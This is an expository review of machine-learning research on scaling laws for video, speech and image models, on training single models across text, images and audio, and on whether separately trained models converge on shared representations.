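Scaling laws are most useful for planning expensive training runs. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), which describes a large video generator, fitted them to image models with 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues used small runs to predict the ImageNet accuracy of a model trained with five times more compute. They predicted 46.39% and got 46.41%.

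A more ambitious forecast comes from Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*. They trained more than 200 video diffusion models on footage from car cameras, with sizes from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and fitted this law, with C in trillions of operations:

L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.154)

The fitted scaling law predicted a loss of 0.0753 for a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times as large as any model used in the fit. The actual loss was 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. Most of both numbers is irreducible loss, which scaling can't remove. The reducible part was 0.0259, 12% higher than the predicted 0.0231. Besnier and colleagues attribute the gap to a lower learning rate (the size of the training steps), which they needed to keep training stable for a model that large.

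*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024), which also tested its method on images, does worse on the same check. It predicted a loss of 0.6414 for a larger model with 1.07 billion parameters, and the actual loss was 0.6340, an error of about 1.2%. But the fitted floor was 0.6183, so the prediction for the reducible part of the loss was nearly 50% too high.

The floor is difficult to estimate. Chickering and colleagues trained six models of 60 million to 2 billion parameters. With all six in the fit, the floor was 0.387 and the exponent 0.037. Without the smallest model, the floor fell to 0.005 and the exponent to 0.014. The two fits are almost indistinguishable within the range of the experiments, and at 10^21 operations both give a loss of 0.615. Yet halving the reducible loss would take about 130 million times more compute under the first fit and more than 10^21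 times more under the second. Neither number is a realistic forecast. The figures in the table above also depend on fitted floors, so they too only illustrate how the formula behaves.

More complicated formulas can also predict effects that do not exist. *RayDer* (2026), which introduces a model that shows a filmed scene from new viewpoints, fitted a law with separate terms for compute and data. The law predicted that extra data would harm models trained with very little compute, but attempts to reproduce this harm failed.

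Data can also run out before compute does, so Besnier and colleagues tested how much new footage matters. They trained a model with 135 million parameters on ever smaller collections, keeping the total number of clips the same, counting repeats. Cutting the collection from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, although the model then trained on each clip about 200 times. With 5.5 hours, the loss rose sharply. They suspect that repetition does little harm because flow matching mixes each clip with new noise every time. A larger model that trains for longer would need more footage.

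### Speech

The loss of speech models also follows a power law, but their language skills have grown slowly. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 transformers on recorded English converted to tokens, without any text. The best split of compute between model size and data was about equal, as in text. They then gave each model pairs of spoken sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability.

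Scores on this test grew with compute to the power 0.021 for speech models and 0.066 for text models. The ratio of the exponents is 3.14, so an improvement that takes 10 times the compute in text would take 10^3.14, or about 1,400 times, in speech. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it would take about 500 times the compute in speech. The best speech model in the study scored 61% on grammar, where guessing would give 50%, while a text model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 80%. The data was probably part of the problem, since the models could only process about a dozen spoken sentences at a time. Training on short synthetic stories that fitted within this limit consistently improved the models' understanding of stories.

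More recent speech models are much larger. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 16 billion parameters trained without text. Their loss and a measure of how much their output resembles real language both follow power laws. Most measures of sound quality stop improving because they are already close to the values for real recordings. The largest model produces emotive speech in several languages and voices but still can't stay coherent over long passages. The paper concludes that better speech representations or joint training with text would help more than further scaling.

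### Lower loss and useful abilities

The gap between loss and usefulness is easiest to see in images. Henighan and colleagues found that a caption gave their largest models about 8 nats of information about a 32 × 32 picture. They estimated that the lowest possible loss for a whole picture of that size was about 6,800 nats. The content a caption describes therefore accounts for roughly a thousandth of the loss, and nearly all the rest comes from the exact colour of each pixel. So a model could noticeably lower its loss by predicting textures better, without learning anything new about the objects in the picture.

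Performance on useful tasks can also keep improving when the loss barely falls. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their 32 × 32 image models to classify ImageNet pictures, and accuracy kept improving smoothly with model size even after the image-prediction loss had almost reached its floor. They concluded that much of the useful information lies in the last few bits of loss. Language is an even clearer example, because its loss falls with the smallest exponent of all, yet scaling has produced many useful abilities. In maths, however, models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on problems harder than those in training.

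Loss is sometimes a good guide to performance. Pearce and colleagues reanalysed earlier work on models that learned to play simple games by imitation, and found a correlation between loss and game score of −0.94 or stronger in each game. For their own world models, loss had a correlation of about 0.8 with two measures of how far generated video differed from real video. These are favourable conditions, because the games have a clear score and the models trained on skilled play.

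In the driving videos, small changes in loss came with obvious changes in ability. Models with fewer than 20 million parameters drew a plausible street but quickly lost track of objects. A model with 135 million correctly continued a left turn but could not keep the motion consistent for long. With 1.1 billion, the videos lost coherence after about 2.5 seconds, while the 9-billion-parameter model's videos stayed coherent for the full five. Its loss was only about 6% below the 1.1-billion-parameter model's 0.0828 after similar training. Standard measures of quality were less consistent. Between these two models, one measure of video quality improved from 89.5 to 75.9 (lower is better), but another worsened from 33.9 to 37.2.

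Chickering and colleagues caution that a low diffusion loss does not guarantee good pictures. The ideal amount of training data ranged from 121 to 294 tokens per parameter across six measures of image quality. Classifying photographs with the same models' internal features required far less data than generating pictures. A company that trained its model to minimise the loss might therefore get one that doesn't suit its customers.

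Predictable progress can also require a great deal of computation. From their fits, Yan and colleagues estimate that pixel-by-pixel prediction would need about 10^24 operations to reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet. An established method that fills in hidden patches of images reaches comparable accuracy with about 2,000 times fewer operations. A company choosing between such methods needs to compare their whole scaling curves, since a method that improves predictably may still need far more computation to reach the same accuracy. Yan and colleagues also mention that, for image recognition, Zhai and colleagues and later Dehghani and colleagues scaled vision transformers to as many as 22 billion parameters.

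### What a shared curve proves

Losses in different modalities still can't be compared when the models share a training objective. Flow matching produced losses of about 0.08 for driving videos and 0.6 for web images, but the two projects used different encoders and different mixtures of noise levels, so the numbers do not show which model learned its data better. Scaling exponents do not depend on the loss's units, but they depend so heavily on the estimated loss floor that a small difference between two modalities may mean nothing.

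A shared formula is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Power laws occur in many systems, including the duration of volcanic eruptions, as Pearce and colleagues note. In their reanalysis, the losses of game-playing models, which were single-layer recurrent networks, also followed power laws. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) reports a power law for networks that compress pictures, and *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) lists several more in speech recognition and translation. Power-law scaling is therefore not specific to transformers or to large general-purpose models. The slope depends more on the data than on the architecture, according to research that Chickering and colleagues cite.

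They also ran a more demanding test that compared the whole course of training instead of the final losses. They rescaled the training curves of models with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters to end at the same point. After the first 15% of training, the curves differed no more than repeated runs of a single model did. Earlier work had found the same pattern, called scaling collapse, in language models. This is better evidence that image and text models learn in a similar way. But simple neural networks show the pattern too, so the most likely common cause is something general about how neural networks train.

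Forecasters still can't use the scaling exponent for text to predict progress in video or speech. For each modality, they need to train a series of small models, estimate the loss floor, and test separately whether lower loss brings the ability people want.

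## Training one model on several modalities at once

The scaling laws above mostly describe models trained on a single kind of data. Commercial models such as Astra learn from text, images, audio and video together, so the modalities may help or hinder one another. DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early attempt at one model for everything. It was a single transformer that used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, hold conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. To find out whether such different tasks help each other, researchers also have to train separate models and compare the results.

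### Synergy and competition

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines synergy and competition between modalities. Two modalities show synergy when one model trained on both does better than two separate models, each trained on as many tokens of its own modality as the joint model. They compete when the joint model does worse. The joint model processes as many tokens as the two separate models combined, so training takes about the same compute either way. But a joint model that only matches the separate models does so with half their combined parameters.

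The study ran more than 250 experiments on text, code, speech, images, molecules written as strings, captioned images and transcribed speech. Its law for a pair of modalities i and j is:

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − C + A/N^α + B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β

N is the number of parameters, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the numbers of training tokens. The part in square brackets, halved, is the average loss of the two separate models. Everything after it is the interaction term. C is the most the two modalities could reduce each other's loss, and it is positive if they share information. The next two terms are the loss added by fitting both modalities into a finite model and by learning both from limited data. Both terms shrink with scale while C stays the same, so competition should eventually turn into synergy.

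Suppose the benefit C is 0.10 and the two penalties are 0.08 and 0.06. The joint model's loss is then 0.04 higher than the average of the separate models. If both exponents are 0.3, using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens halves the penalties to 0.04 and 0.03, and the joint model's loss is 0.03 lower than the average.

Aghajanyan and colleagues used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict that a joint speech and text model would match separate models with the least compute at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a joint model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate models. The forecast held well outside the fitted range, but it covered only one pair of modalities. The comparison also averages the losses on speech and text, so a large gain in speech could hide slightly worse performance on text. The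 two don't improve in step. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, progress on speech stalled for about 15,000 training steps while the average loss kept falling smoothly.

### Text helps images more than images help text

Later experiments measured separately how text affects image generation and how visual data affects text prediction. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token of text and to generate images by flow matching. They tried every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text with the same amounts of visual data. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently lowered the image generation loss and made the images match their prompts better. Adding visual data to a fixed amount of text hardly changed the text results.

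A larger comparison trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with 520 billion tokens of visual data. The researchers measured text performance by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens. On web text like the training data, the model that had also seen video did slightly better than the text-only model, and the one that had seen captioned images did slightly worse. On a collection of notes unlike the training data, every mixture did somewhat worse relative to text alone. Tong and colleagues attribute the harm to the captions rather than the pictures. Computer-written captions, whose wording differed most from ordinary web text, worsened text perplexity the most.

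*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports a similar asymmetry. The experiment described earlier held visual data at 50 billion tokens and increased text to as many as 200 billion, which improved both image understanding and image generation. Another experiment held the text fixed and increased the visual data. Training on captioned images, which teaches the model to describe pictures, slightly lowered its language scores but improved its image generation. Training on image-generation data had no clear effect on language or image understanding.

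There is some evidence that training on images can improve a model's performance on text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared matched training runs with and without the visual content. The scaling law for text was nearly the same in both, and so was the average score on 15 text benchmarks. The models trained with images did better in coding, general understanding and commonsense reasoning, but since the averages were nearly the same, they can't also have gained much in the remaining categories of knowledge, mathematics and logic.

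*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) studied a small task of looking up information about objects in a text. After further training on images, and then on a mix of images and text, a model's accuracy on text outside its training range rose from 37.2% to 69.5%. The text-only model had tracked objects almost entirely by their position in the text. Training on images taught it to track them by what they were, and it kept this more robust method when it went back to text. The images helped by removing a shortcut, not by adding facts needed for the text task, and this may be how visual data most often helps language.

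### More tokens, or better ones

Adding text also lengthened the training, so a fair test needs experiments with a fixed total budget.

One of them, in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, gave every model a trillion tokens and changed only the proportions. The rest of each mixture was split evenly between understanding and generating images:

| Share of text | Average score on visual question answering |
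|---|---|
| 10% | 32.7 |
| 30% | 35.0 |
| 50% | 37.0 |
| 70% | 38.1 |
| 90% | 35.8 |

Replacing images with text makes a model better at answering questions about images, up to a point. The scores rise unevenly from row to row and span only about five points. Still, the result resolves the question left open by the earlier experiment, at least for models of about this size. A laboratory that spends most of its budget on images would do better to spend more of it on text.

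Tong and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and answers plus 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text. Each mixture produced a better model than 100 billion tokens of visual questions and answers. The gain may reflect the variety of the data as well as its modality, because a model may run out of new things to learn sooner from a narrow dataset than from a broad one.

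With the same compute (10^21 operations), the joint model had a text perplexity of 13.3, against 13.6 for the text-only model, and a Fréchet inception distance of 39.3, against 41.5 for the image-only model (lower is better for both). With a different architecture, the joint model was still slightly ahead on images (39.2 against 39.8) but slightly behind on text (12.3 against 12.0). The benefit to text is too small to rely on, since it became a loss when the architecture changed.

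### Tests that depend on language

Much of what researchers call visual ability depends on language. Visual question answering requires a model to understand a question and often to know facts about the world. The usual tests of image generation check whether a picture matches a written prompt. Tong and colleagues suggest this dependence is probably why text helps image generation in their experiments.

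A larger experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* supports their explanation. It compared two models, each with 13.5 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. The first used half of its tokens for text, a quarter for understanding images and a quarter for generating them. The second moved 400 billion tokens from image generation to text, which left only 5% for generation. The second model followed prompts better, scoring 0.482 compared with 0.467 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects and arrangements. It also scored higher on visual question answering, at 43.1 compared with 41.4. But its image generation loss was worse, at 0.272 compared with 0.261, and its pictures were slightly less realistic. This suggests that the extra text helped the model learn what to draw more than how to draw it.

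Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, measured this split directly. They trained 268 models on text, images and audio, with up to 8.3 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. For data that a model sees only once, their law for modality m is:

L = E + A/[N·exp(c(1 − h))]^α + B/[D·exp(Σ vₖhₖ)]^β

Every constant has its own value for each modality. The modality's share of the training tokens is h, and the share of another modality k is hₖ. The constant c determines how many of the model's N parameters remain useful to the modality when others share them. The constant vₖ determines how much modality k's data adds to or subtracts from the modality's own D tokens.

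Text interfered with images as a whole (v = −0.58). Khandelwal and colleagues then fitted the two visual skills separately. Text helped understanding, measured as the loss in predicting a caption from an image (v = +0.40), but hurt generating the image from the caption (v = −0.72). In a mixture that is 90% text, each token of image data therefore counts as about 1.4 tokens for understanding and 0.5 for generation.

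Language-heavy tests can't explain all of the gains from text, however. In the experiment with 50 billion visual tokens, extra text also lowered the loss on images generated without a prompt. In *TextTeacher* (2026), training an image network with an additional signal from a text encoder, whose weights stayed fixed, improved the network's accuracy. The gain was larger when some of the training labels were wrong, and the finished network had no text component. The text signal also helped more than a comparable signal from an image model.

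### Shared structure, or just easier training

Such gains may arise because text and images describe the same world, so a model that has learned about the world from text has less to learn from images. But training on data that contains no information about the world can also produce gains.

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, models trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of pictures. Compared with training on text alone, text perplexity was 0.21 lower when the pictures were single-colour rectangles, 0.18 lower when they were random noise, and 0.075 higher when they were real photographs. Likewise, text made of repeated single letters lowered the loss in image generation more than real web text did. The gain probably didn't come from spreading the text over more training steps, because models that processed the other modality without learning from it did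 about as well as those that never saw it.

Images of blue rectangles can't teach a model English. If training on them improves its performance on text, the most likely explanation is that an easy second task somehow improves the training of the weights that the modalities share, while a hard one also uses up capacity. A lower loss is therefore not enough to show that knowledge has transferred from one modality to another. Researchers also need a control with meaningless data or a test for a specific piece of knowledge.

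The same paper includes a test of the second kind, using computer-generated scenes of simple objects with captions and questions. The researchers removed one concept, such as "yellow" or "four or more objects", from the data for one of two visual skills and kept it in the data for the other. Every model had the same budget of data and compute, and a control model was trained without the concept.

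Models that had been trained on a spatial relation, size or number only through captions and questions could draw it better than the control models, but this was not true of colours or shapes. Learning to draw a concept gave models almost no help in answering questions about it, apart from a slight benefit for counting. However, a model that had drawn a yellow object learned to recognise yellow much faster in later training. Over 2,000 steps, such models' average accuracy was 0.13 to 0.27 higher than that of the control models, depending on the colour or shape. Some knowledge was thus present in the weights but unusable until a little direct training connected it to the new task. Each concept had only about 100 test prompts, and the scenes were far simpler than photographs.

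### Which weights the modalities share

Whether modalities help each other also depends on whether they share each layer's attention, its feed-forward network or both. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes versions of the blank-picture and repeated-letter experiments with different parts shared. When text and images shared everything, both did worse than in separate models, and text perplexity rose by 0.27. With shared attention but separate feed-forward networks, text perplexity fell by 0.21. Separating attention as well reduced that improvement to 0.045, and separating everything removed it.

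Many recent models leave this choice to training by using a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In the models of Tong and colleagues, each token went to 16 of 256 experts. Some experts came to handle mostly text and others mostly images, although none was assigned a modality in advance. More specialised in text than in images.

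This may explain why Khandelwal and colleagues found more interference. Their models also used experts, but each token used two chosen from only 16, plus one that every token used. The researchers found no division of experts by modality. Their models generated images by predicting codebook entries, while Tong and colleagues' models did so by removing noise. Either difference could account for the disagreement.

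Audio lost the most from sharing a model with other modalities. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that when a modality makes up a tenth of the training tokens, 66% of the model's parameters remain effective for it if it is text, 47% if it is images and 19% if it is audio. Images also interfered strongly with audio. Audio had almost no effect on the other modalities, and its small estimated benefits to them were within the margin of uncertainty.

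Sharing a model also makes it harder to choose the right amount of data. In ordinary transformers, Tong and colleagues estimated that the ideal number of training tokens grows with compute to the power 0.53 for text and 0.63 for images. If a model with a billion parameters has the right balance of text and images, one with a trillion would need about 51 times as many image tokens for each text token. With a mixture of experts, the exponents were 0.59 and 0.64, and the factor is about 10. But Khandelwal and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate for both text and images, so these extrapolations are very uncertain.

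### Early and late fusion

Researchers use the terms early fusion and late fusion to describe either a model's architecture or the timing of its training. In the architectural sense, an early-fusion model feeds image patches almost directly into the same transformer as the text, while a late-fusion model first passes them through a separate vision encoder. In the timing sense, early fusion means training on several modalities from the start, and late fusion means training on text first and adding images afterwards. The two senses are independent, because a model with a separate encoder can still train on all modalities from the first step.

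Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, compared early and late fusion by training 457 models from scratch. All of the models took in images and text but produced only text. Loss scaled with compute to the power −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11% for both. The late-fusion models needed more parameters to reach the same loss, used more memory and took longer to train. After fine-tuning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on visual questions with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion. A separate encoder is therefore convenient for developers who already have one, but it gives no lasting advantage.

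They also compared a model that began with the weights of a language model, already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text, with one trained from scratch. On captions, the model trained from scratch caught up after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data, less than a twentieth of the number of text tokens the language model had trained on. On plain text and on web pages containing images, it needed up to a trillion tokens of mixed data.

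In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) estimated that a text token is worth 0.013 of a caption token for predicting captions, so 100 billion tokens of text replace only about 1.3 billion tokens of captioned images. In the 90% text mixture above, Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate for understanding works out to roughly 0.05. For web pages that mix text and images, by contrast, a text token was worth slightly more than a token from the pages, which resemble ordinary text. Text can still improve visual question answering considerably, because the questions require knowledge and reasoning that predicting short captions doesn't.

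The timing of fusion involves a trade-off between captioning and language ability. Liew and colleagues trained each model on 56 billion tokens and varied only their order. In models with a billion parameters, moving all the text to the front lowered the final loss on captions from 0.97 to 0.87. But it raised the loss on text from 3.0 to 5.9, because the last phase contained no text and the model lost much of its language ability. A less extreme schedule, whose last phase was 78% captions, gave a caption loss of 0.90 and a text loss of 3.2. The gains on captions did not carry over to visual question answering, where no order was consistently best. The difference in caption loss between the two extreme schedules also shrank as the models grew, from 0.159 at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at a billion.

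*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* makes a stronger case for starting early. In one experiment with a trillion tokens, visual scores fell steadily as the initial text-only phase grew longer. But the models with longer text-only phases were also trained on less visual data, from 500 billion visual tokens down to 100 billion, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. A fairer comparison used 2 trillion tokens and gave both models the same amount of visual data. The model trained on mixed data from the start scored 41.4 on visual question answering and 52.9 on language, against 40.7 and 51.8 for the model that received images only after 60% of training. Starting early therefore helps, but only by about a point.

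The researchers also found that, among models that had started with text, those with a longer text-only phase had weaker activity in the image-processing parts of the network and gave less attention to image tokens when answering. A strong language model can often guess the answer to a question about a picture without using the picture, so part of the gain from improving vision through language may come from better guessing. Robot policies that reuse vision-language models may have the same problem, which could cause a robot to miss an object it reaches for.

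### From laboratory models to frontier models

The largest experiments here trained models with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, or with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The 13.5-billion-parameter models used only 1.5 billion parameters for each token. Astra's training text alone was more than five times the size of the larger dataset, and the largest commercial models may have more than a trillion parameters, so applying these results to models of that scale requires a lot of extrapolation.

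Competition for capacity should matter less at that scale, as both laws for mixtures predict. Shukor and colleagues found that the advantage of a mixture of experts over an ordinary transformer shrank as models grew, perhaps because larger models have more room for both modalities. Interference between datasets may not disappear, because in Khandelwal and colleagues' law it depends on proportions, not on size. Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens is equivalent to removing about 50 billion text tokens. By their estimates for text, that raises the part of the loss that depends on data by less than 2%, which frontier laboratories can tolerate. Their law predicted most losses of a model with 12.6 billion parameters within a few percent, although much of each loss was irreducible.

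The benefits of text for vision are harder to extrapolate. In the fixed-budget experiment they peaked at 70% text, and frontier models have already trained on a great deal of text, so another trillion words may improve their vision much less than the first trillion did. Most of the experiments stopped after pretraining or a short round of fine-tuning. Commercial developers add long reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, and that stage could strengthen or weaken the links between modalities.

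Scale might also change the direction of transfer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* raises the possibility that a very large model could use image generation as an internal simulator to reason better about the physical world. Its experiments, on text and still images, showed no such effect. Video is a better test, because a model that predicts the next frame has to represent how things move. Tong and colleagues report a small result consistent with this. They trained models to predict what a moving robot's camera would see next, and used the predictions to plan its route. Replacing half of 100 billion tokens of navigation data with ordinary video made the planning more accurate. With 200 billion tokens in total, navigation data needed to make up only about 1% of the mixture.

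## Whether models trained on different data learn similar representations

The experiments above combined several modalities in one model. Researchers can also look for what modalities have in common by comparing models trained separately, one on text and another on images. If such models represent the world in similar ways, knowledge from one modality should be easy to reuse in the other.

### Measuring similarity

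A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at one of its layers. Researchers compare two networks by checking whether they relate inputs in the same way, such as whether each network's list for a robin is similar to its list for a parrot. Comparing the two networks' lists number by number wouldn't work, because the lists may differ in length and the order of the numbers is arbitrary.

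The most common measure in this debate is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. A researcher takes n images with captions, feeds the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and finds each item's k nearest neighbours in both. The score of item i is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

s(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

The overall score is the average of the items' scores. Suppose k is 2 and the items are six captioned photographs, of a robin, a parrot, a penguin, an aeroplane, a bus and a lorry. In the vision model, the robin's nearest neighbours are the parrot and the aeroplane, which also appears against the sky. In the language model, they are the parrot and the penguin. One of the two neighbours matches, so the robin scores 0.5. If the aeroplane also scores 0.5 and the other four items score 1 each, the overall score is 0.83.

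That is less impressive than it looks because each item has only five possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would score 2/5, or 0.4, on average. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for the usual test with 1,024 items and k = 10.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know objects only by their shadows on the wall, with images and sentences as the shadows in this case.

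Huh and colleagues argue that photographs and sentences both reflect the same world, so a model that predicts either well must capture some of its regularities. Models could represent those regularities in many different ways and still predict well, but they give three reasons why representations should become more similar with scale. First, larger models train on more varied data, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, a larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is a single best one. Third, neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency should grow with size, which would keep large networks from settling on complicated, dissimilar ones.

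They also prove convergence for an idealised world, a sequence of separate events that each modality records in its own one-to-one code. The proof concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In the ideal solution, the dot product of the representations of a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

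P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each occurs 1% of the time and they occur together 0.5% of the time, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and K is the natural log of 50, or about 3.9. If pictures and words each encode the same events one-to-one, these frequencies are the same in both, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on words would arrive at the same value.

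The weakest premise is that images and text each encode the underlying world one-to-one. A photograph has many possible captions, and no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that two models can align only to the extent that their modalities share information. Colour is a favourable case. When they arranged colours by how often the colours occur near one another in photographs, and separately by how language models represent their names, both arrangements roughly matched human perception.

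### Alignment scores and model size

Huh and colleagues tested language models from three families against several vision models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest alignment score. Alignment rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. But the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

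In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report an alignment score of 0.143 on the Wikipedia data between a DINOv3 vision model and a language model with 8 billion parameters, compared with about 0.5 for pairs of models from the same modality. With cleaner, more descriptive captions, the best pairs of separately trained text and image models scored above 0.3. That was higher than CLIP, which was trained to match images to captions, but lower than a newer network of the same kind. Poor captions therefore caused much of the original gap with same-modality pairs, but a clear gap remains.

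Another objection is that larger models can score higher on similarity for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures rise when models use more numbers to represent each input. They add that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair is more likely to score well by luck. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their inputs, repeated the whole procedure, and counted only similarity above the shuffled level.

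The correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare all pairs of items, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), whose correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. CKA can mislead without such controls. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 comparison of language models, networks with random weights had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

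Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that comparing local measures with CKA changes two things at once, since CKA covers distant items and also depends on exact distances. They built a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. It joins all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that both models share. After the correction for chance, this overlap also grew with model capability. When they required the distances to match as well, the trend weakened both locally and globally. Convergence thus extends beyond nearby items, but it concerns which items are related much more than how far apart they are.

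### Larger samples and newer models

Sample size is a more serious problem. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% and may be only loosely related. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 15 million items, where the ten nearest are close matches. The score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, and the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

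When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items at every dataset size, the similarity score held steady. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions raised other measures of similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words, so short captions don't fully explain the difference.

Whether alignment rises with model ability is also in dispute. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models on the original Wikipedia data. When they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to plain text prediction. It was weak between text and video and flat between text and audio, though they tested fewer models on those pairs.

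Herbst and colleagues found that the trend returns with better captions. Across 21 language models, alignment on detailed human-written captions had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge test. The correlation was 0.59 after a language model had cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability. However, they used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their results support the trend only for broad categories. No comparable evidence shows text and image models converging on fine detail.

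### Training data that already links the modalities

Even the shared categories may come more from people than from the world. People choose what to photograph, and they write about the same things. The training data of supposedly separate models also overlaps. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, showed pictures of written words to DINOv3 models, which had trained without captions or labels. In the two largest models, words with related meanings had similar representations. The models probably learned this from writing in photographs, such as signs and packaging.

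Text contains a great deal of information about how things look. *Learning to See Before Seeing*, a 2025 study of visual priors, traces some of language models' visual knowledge to their text pretraining. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) found that prompting a text-only model to "see" made its representations more similar to those of a vision encoder.

Scientific models can be used to test for convergence without web pages or captions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models that take in molecules as strings of characters, graphs or three-dimensional coordinates. The better a model predicted energies, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. This supports the idea that models can converge without human descriptions linking their data. But these formats describe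 the same atoms fairly completely, so they are much closer to the idealised one-to-one code than a photograph and its caption are.

### Reusing one model's weights on another modality

Similar neighbourhoods don't guarantee that anyone can use one model's knowledge in another. Connecting the two models tests this more directly.

The strictest test uses no captioned images. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched images to text by comparing only the patterns of similarity within each set. This worked for many small problems. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that the method is unreliable with one vision encoder and one text encoder, failing in 68 of 105 attempts. When they pooled several encoders of each kind, every pair aligned. The shared structure is therefore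 strong enough to match images with texts, but often too weak to detect with a single pair of models.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, allowed a little training on captions. They kept an image encoder and a language model with 6 billion parameters frozen, meaning that training didn't change their weights, and trained only one matrix to convert the encoder's output into input for the language model. They then counted how often the resulting caption named the animal in a photograph:

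| Image encoder | Correct animal named |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.4% |
| BEIT, trained on images alone | 13% |
| NFRN50, trained on images with category labels | 43% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 59% |

When captions based on BEIT named the wrong animal, they usually named a similar one, about as similar as in CLIP's mistakes. General appearance carried over from an encoder that had never trained on language, but exact names mostly didn't. When answering questions about pictures, the language model did worse with BEIT's output (32%) than with no picture (37%). Fine-tuning BEIT on category labels more than doubled its score on one captioning benchmark, raising it slightly above CLIP's. So a simple matrix works well mainly when the image encoder has already learned the distinctions that words express.

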